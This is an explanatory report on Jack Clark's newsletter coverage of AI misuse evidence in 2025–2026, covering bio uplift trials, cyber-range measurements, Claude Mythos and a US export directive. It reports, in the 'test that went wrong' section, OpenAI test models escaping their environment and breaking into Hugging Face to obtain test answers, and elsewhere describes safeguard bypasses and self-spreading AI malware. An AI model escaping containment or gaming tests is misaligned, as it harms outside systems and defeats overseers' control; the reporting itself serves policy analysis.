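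The two studies also measured different things. A novice can copy a model's correct answer into a test form, but has to carry out a correct laboratory instruction, notice when something has gone wrong and try again. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher, concluded that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology were falling faster than the physical ones. It also raises the possibility, which neither study tested, that a novice could design an experiment with AI and pay an automated laboratory to carry it out. That would avoid many of the difficulties the participants had, although the laboratory might notice what the novice was asking it to make.

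Both studies used models that are now old. By December 2026, even the newest were about 16 months old. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. Hong and colleagues began in June 2025 with the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 models and several from OpenAI, including o3. That August they added GPT-5 and, four days before the trial ended, Claude Opus 4.1.

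Righetti proposed running such trials every six months to check the results of the quicker written tests. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which he considered comparable to the cost of leading biology question sets. He thought people able to run the trials were scarcer than money. He also warned that trials may underestimate how much models can help people who have had longer to learn to use them. The February result is a useful baseline for mid-2025, but it cannot rule out a larger effect from the models of late 2026.

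### What Clark told his readers

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, covered the Zhang study on 2 March under the headline "AIs can teach people anything, including how to get better at making bioweapons". His account was more careful than the headline. He wrote that novices with models were "still quite ineffective", that results varied between subjects and that models had not helped with the long virology task. He also doubted whether some of the results would replicate, because so few people had taken part. (He put the number at one or two for most of the tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe a group of ten. He may have been counting people per question.)

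Clark's main conclusion was that "LLMs are good at teaching people things", whatever the subject. He reasoned that when a field becomes easier to enter, more people enter it, and "you get more of the good and more of the bad". He made the same argument about dual use to the Security Council in 2023, and an experiment now supports it.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well people answered questions while using a model, not what they could do without it afterward, so the experiment does not quite show that the models taught them. About four fifths of those with models reported getting direct answers to key questions. Such answers could still help an attacker, who can also keep a model open, but this help differs from training and is probably less useful for laboratory work.

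Clark did not mention the Active Site trial in that issue or in the ones before and after it, 446 and 448. The omission matters because the trial tested what Zhang and colleagues had called an "urgent open question", whether their results carry over to physical laboratories. The trial was larger than their study and mostly did not support Clark's warning, while their study did. Clark clearly cared about this question. In issue 446, published five days after the trial, he covered LABBench2, a set of 1,900 tasks for AI in science, and wrote that AI has to act in the physical world if it is to transform science. He also reported that models handled exact DNA sequences unreliably, one of the weaknesses that had hampered Active Site's novices.

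*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI help, criticises both Clark's coverage and the study itself. Its main objection is that the tasks were too benign to reveal much about weapons. It argues that only the long virology task was truly dual use, and models failed to help with that one. The objection is strongest against Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards hardly limit dangerous use. They inferred this from the 89.6% of participants with models who gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. But if most questions were harmless enough for a model to answer, few participants would have met a refusal.

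The objection goes too far in dismissing the other tasks. Practical questions about viruses and human pathogens test knowledge that can serve either purpose, even when a model has no reason to refuse them. The post also accuses Clark of conflating a relative gain on simulated tasks with a real-world threat. That criticism is fair to his headline but less fair to his text, which said how poorly the novices still performed.

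### Scientists who hid their purpose

Neither trial involved anyone who meant harm, but in September 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a report on malicious uses of Claude that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covered seven kinds of harm, from fraud to surveillance. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, it includes five cases of biological research that could help someone develop weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

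McPhillips reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the cases included possible gain-of-function research, which gives a disease agent new or stronger abilities. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a scientist in a case from May wanted Claude's help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. WDBO described one request, possibly the same one, as an attempt to make a virus more harmful.

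Anthropic said the users had got around its regional blocks and tried to "obfuscate the purpose of their research to evade our safeguards". Getting around the blocks is weak evidence of bad intent, since any scientist in a blocked country would have to do the same to use Claude. Hiding the purpose of the research is more suspicious. But Anthropic was unsure what the scientists were trying to do, and partly for that reason it did not name them, their institutions, their countries or the agents they were studying.

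This uncertainty is hard to avoid in biology. In a post about safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic pointed out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. It warned that sophisticated actors can exploit such ambiguity to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

In these cases, trained scientists sought Claude's help with sensitive work and concealed its purpose. This does not establish uplift, because nobody knows how far they would have got without Claude. Help with a grant application, for instance, may save scientists time without adding to what they can do in a laboratory.

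The participants also differed from the novices in the February trials. Anthropic separately tested 33 biologists with doctoral-level expertise in a planning exercise that it reported in 2026 with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Those with models scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, though the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. Like OpenAI's 2024 study of biologists, the exercise assessed plans on paper. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but the newer result is much harder to dismiss as chance.

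Outsiders again have only Anthropic's account of the five cases. In comments to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, objected that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

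## 2026: measured cyberattack ability, Claude Mythos and the case for binding rules

Nobody can run a real biological attack as an experiment, so the evidence on biology remained indirect. Cyberattacks are easier to study because a model can attempt a whole attack on a simulated network while testers measure how far it gets. In 2026 researchers outside the companies that sell the models made several such measurements, and Clark covered them in his newsletter.

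### From single flaws to whole attacks

In January, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 442*, described tests by Sean Heelan, an independent researcher. Heelan asked Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Both models did very well. Heelan expected hacking to become an industrial process, limited less by how many hackers a state or group employs than by how many tokens it can use. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.)

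Clark warned that QuickJS is much simpler than the equivalent software in Chrome or Firefox, where the work may be harder for models. He bet that most attack and defence would move to "machine speed", with people no longer involved in most critical decisions. He guessed that attackers would have the advantage, because defences take time to deploy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's body for testing AI models, then tested entire attacks. It built two cyber ranges, simulated networks where testers can try attacks without doing harm. One represents a corporate network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 450* that, with a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

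The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The run covered 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the estimated expert time, because the remaining ten steps would take an expert about three times as long, on average, as the completed ones.

Clark's headline called this "a scaling law for AI cyberattacks". The phrase fits better than it did for bioweapon design in 2025, because AISI compared several models on the same attack and varied how much computation they could use during the attack, rather than in training. Clark wrote that attackers could not yet "set it and forget it", but he expected models to make attacks cheaper and attackers more numerous.

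AISI's ranges had no live defenders. In a real company, someone may notice a strange login, disconnect a machine or change a stolen password. If defenders had a 10% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, an intruder would complete all 32 steps unnoticed about 3% of the time (0.9³²). With a 2% chance per step, the figure would be about 52%. An attacker's prospects therefore depend heavily on the chance of detection, which the range does not measure. The designers also arranged the flaws so that they lead to the target, while a real network may have no such path. However, criminals can try thousands of companies and need only one with poor defences.

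The ranges don't measure uplift either, since the model works alone and nobody attempts the same attack with ordinary tools for comparison. This matters less than it would in biology, because someone whose model can finish a cyberattack by itself needs little skill beyond giving the instruction.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured models' progress at hacking by how long the tasks they can do would take a human expert. According to Clark in *Import AI 452*, its researchers used seven existing sets of hacking tasks and a new set of 291 tasks, for which ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times. The researchers then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, which was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. The models themselves may take much more or less time.

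The length had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. If it is $H_0$ now and the doubling time is $d$ months, then after $t$ months it will be:

$$H(t)=H_0\cdot 2^{t/d}$$

At the slower rate, 3.2 hours would grow to about 7.5 hours in a year, and at the faster rate to nearly 14, so the forecast depends heavily on which period one extrapolates from. Clark lists only three models from before 2024, so the long trend has little early data behind it, and the faster one covers only about two years. A 50% success rate is more than enough for an attacker who can try again unnoticed, but poor for one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

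Clark concluded that AI is an "everything machine" whose helpful and harmful abilities grow together in biology, physics and computer security. He had told the Security Council much the same in 2023, but he could now cite a measured trend for computer security.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The model had found previously unknown flaws in every major web browser and operating system, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could help fix the flaws. The US Treasury secretary summoned the leaders of American banks to discuss the danger, and British banking regulators did the same.

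Clark defended the decision at a conference in Washington on 13 April. He said earlier models had shown hacking ability when researchers worked to draw it out, so Anthropic expected its next very large model to show it without that effort. "This is not a special model," he said, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to follow a year to a year and a half later. He also said that "the government has to know about this stuff", as Cyber Daily reported, and that Anthropic had briefed the Trump administration on Mythos. At the time, Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

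If Clark was right about the competition, holding Mythos back could gain only limited time. He had written in 2024 that withholding GPT-2 could not have worked for long either. This time, however, the organisations with access could use the delay to repair software. Cyber Daily reported that 99% of the flaws Mythos had found remained unpatched. Outsiders could check few of Anthropic's claims, because publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

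Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, and the discoveries in browsers and operating systems are evidence only of the first. Those discoveries would matter less if Mythos turned out to be no better than other models at finding flaws. But it could still help attackers if it was unusually good at exploiting them, because many organisations are slow to fix even well-known flaws.

Clark's forecast about Chinese models may have been too relaxed. In issue 465 of his newsletter, he covered AISI's first public comparison of open-weight and closed models. On 70 narrow hacking tests, two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was wider on the 32-step range, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model almost seven months older and the other Chinese model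 did worse. Even that is well short of a year, though the lag behind Mythos could be longer if Mythos was ahead of the trend.

In *Import AI 467*, under the headline "Self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here", Clark gave an example of what attackers might do with a model that no company supervises. Researchers from the University of Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere had built a prototype malicious program that spreads between computers and runs an open-weight model on the machines it captures. It completed a full attack about 37% of the time. The researchers had supplied it with prepared tools, and they left parts of the design out of the public paper. The headline overstates the result, since the program was a laboratory prototype, but its model dated from 2025 and could run on a single graphics chip.

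### Crimes, and a test that went wrong

Neither tests of a model's ability nor the presence of AI in a crime shows how much criminals have gained from AI. For example, thieves might get into a company by ordinary fraud and then hijack an AI tool that the company runs. The theft would expose a new weakness in companies that use AI, but it would be weak evidence of uplift, because the thieves got in without a model's help.

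In 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which it had made less likely to refuse hacking requests. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Clark called it "less of a warning shot and more of a warning kaboom". He pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously set up controlled experiments to draw out such behaviour, but that this time nobody had.

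Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so this accident belongs with Clark's warnings about unpredictable systems. It is also relevant to misuse because Hugging Face's systems were in everyday use and nobody had designed them to be solvable, which addresses part of the objection to AISI's ranges. A person with the same models could presumably have ordered such an attack, but ordinary customers do not get models whose refusals have been reduced.

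### What the US government did in June

In March 2026 the White House published a plan for AI legislation that gave American companies largely free rein. GZERO Media notes that this was before Mythos. On 2 June an executive order created a voluntary arrangement for companies and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. A week later Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on general sale with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. A companion model, Mythos 5, stayed restricted.

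On 12 June the government forced both offline. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Officials had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw them, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. The letter arrived soon after 5 p.m. and threatened criminal and civil penalties, Fortune (2026) reported.

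A warning from Amazon, an Anthropic investor whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, prompted the directive. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) adds that the government ran its own tests, according to a US official. The seriousness of the problem is still disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic later acknowledged, according to a Free Press Journal summary, that in one instance the model had also written code demonstrating a vulnerability. Cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

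David Sacks, by now an adviser to President Trump, took the other side. He alleged that Amodei had called the bypass no serious risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, was now accusing it of taking a cyber threat too lightly.

Lutnick gave a separate reason in his letter, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had told companies in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export.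 An Anthropic customer sued, and four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick to explain his decision. On 26 June he let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk.

None of these accounts traces the order to anything Clark said, but Anthropic's warnings probably contributed indirectly. Since April the company had been telling officials and the public that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands, so a report that Fable's safeguards had failed was likely to alarm them. Politics may have mattered too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* records speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain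 risk in February. The government did not publish the order or its reasoning, so outsiders could not confirm why it issued the order.

The episode also exposed a gap in what Clark had been asking for since 2023. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. But no law specified what result should stop a release, who could decide that, or how a company could appeal.

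### From voluntary tests to legal duties

Anthropic called for legislation. On the day of the order, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The policy framework it published that June would make tests mandatory, cover four categories of risk and give an agency the power to act.

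Clark discussed the idea on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast on 17 June, while the models were still offline. The hosts asked whether he would support a law requiring an outside laboratory to sign off on new models, as auditors do for company accounts. He replied that Anthropic had "recently proposed something along those lines", according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. A year earlier he had told Congress that it was too early for minimum requirements, and in 2024 he had doubted the wisdom of agencies that put up barriers to deployment.

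He explained the difficulty by comparing AI models to jet engines. A government can treat an engine in an airliner differently from one in a missile, but an AI model's valuable and dangerous abilities come in the same product. As one remedy, he suggested borrowing "know-your-customer" rules from banking, which require firms to check who their clients are. A drug company could then use the most powerful biological models while the general public could not. This would work better against anonymous amateurs than against trained scientists who conceal their purpose, like those in Anthropic's misuse report that September.

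Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test AI models. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and legal requirements would follow once the tests had been shown to work. Clark welcomed this as part of an emerging industry consensus and described Anthropic's own proposals as "somewhat toothier".

Any law that lets an agency block a model must specify how much proof the agency needs. A strict standard would protect companies from another order like the one in June, and Anthropic had good reason to want that. But it could prevent the agency from acting on early evidence. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without having established that Claude Opus 4 needed them, and a government with the same evidence could hardly have proved to a court that the model was dangerous. Sacks thought the whole direction was wrong.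 In August he complained that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune reported Amodei's reply that Silicon Valley's libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down.

Clark asked for more in his broadcast interviews. "Right now, it's like the AI industry has a gas pedal", he told the BBC in June, but no brake (The Interview, *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder*, 2026). He wanted the world to have the option of pausing AI research while keeping the benefits for biology and medicine, although in 2024 he had increasingly disagreed with calls for a worldwide pause. In September he told NPR that slowing AI down is a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, 2026).

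The brake mainly responds to a different danger, that AI systems will soon develop their successors without people. AISI's and Lyptus's measurements give it little direct support. They are better evidence for testing models before release and controlling who can use the strongest ones. Such rules work only while a few companies hold those models. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to let anyone download it, Clark wrote that most ideas in AI policy depend on that kind of control, and that models like this one "completely change this".
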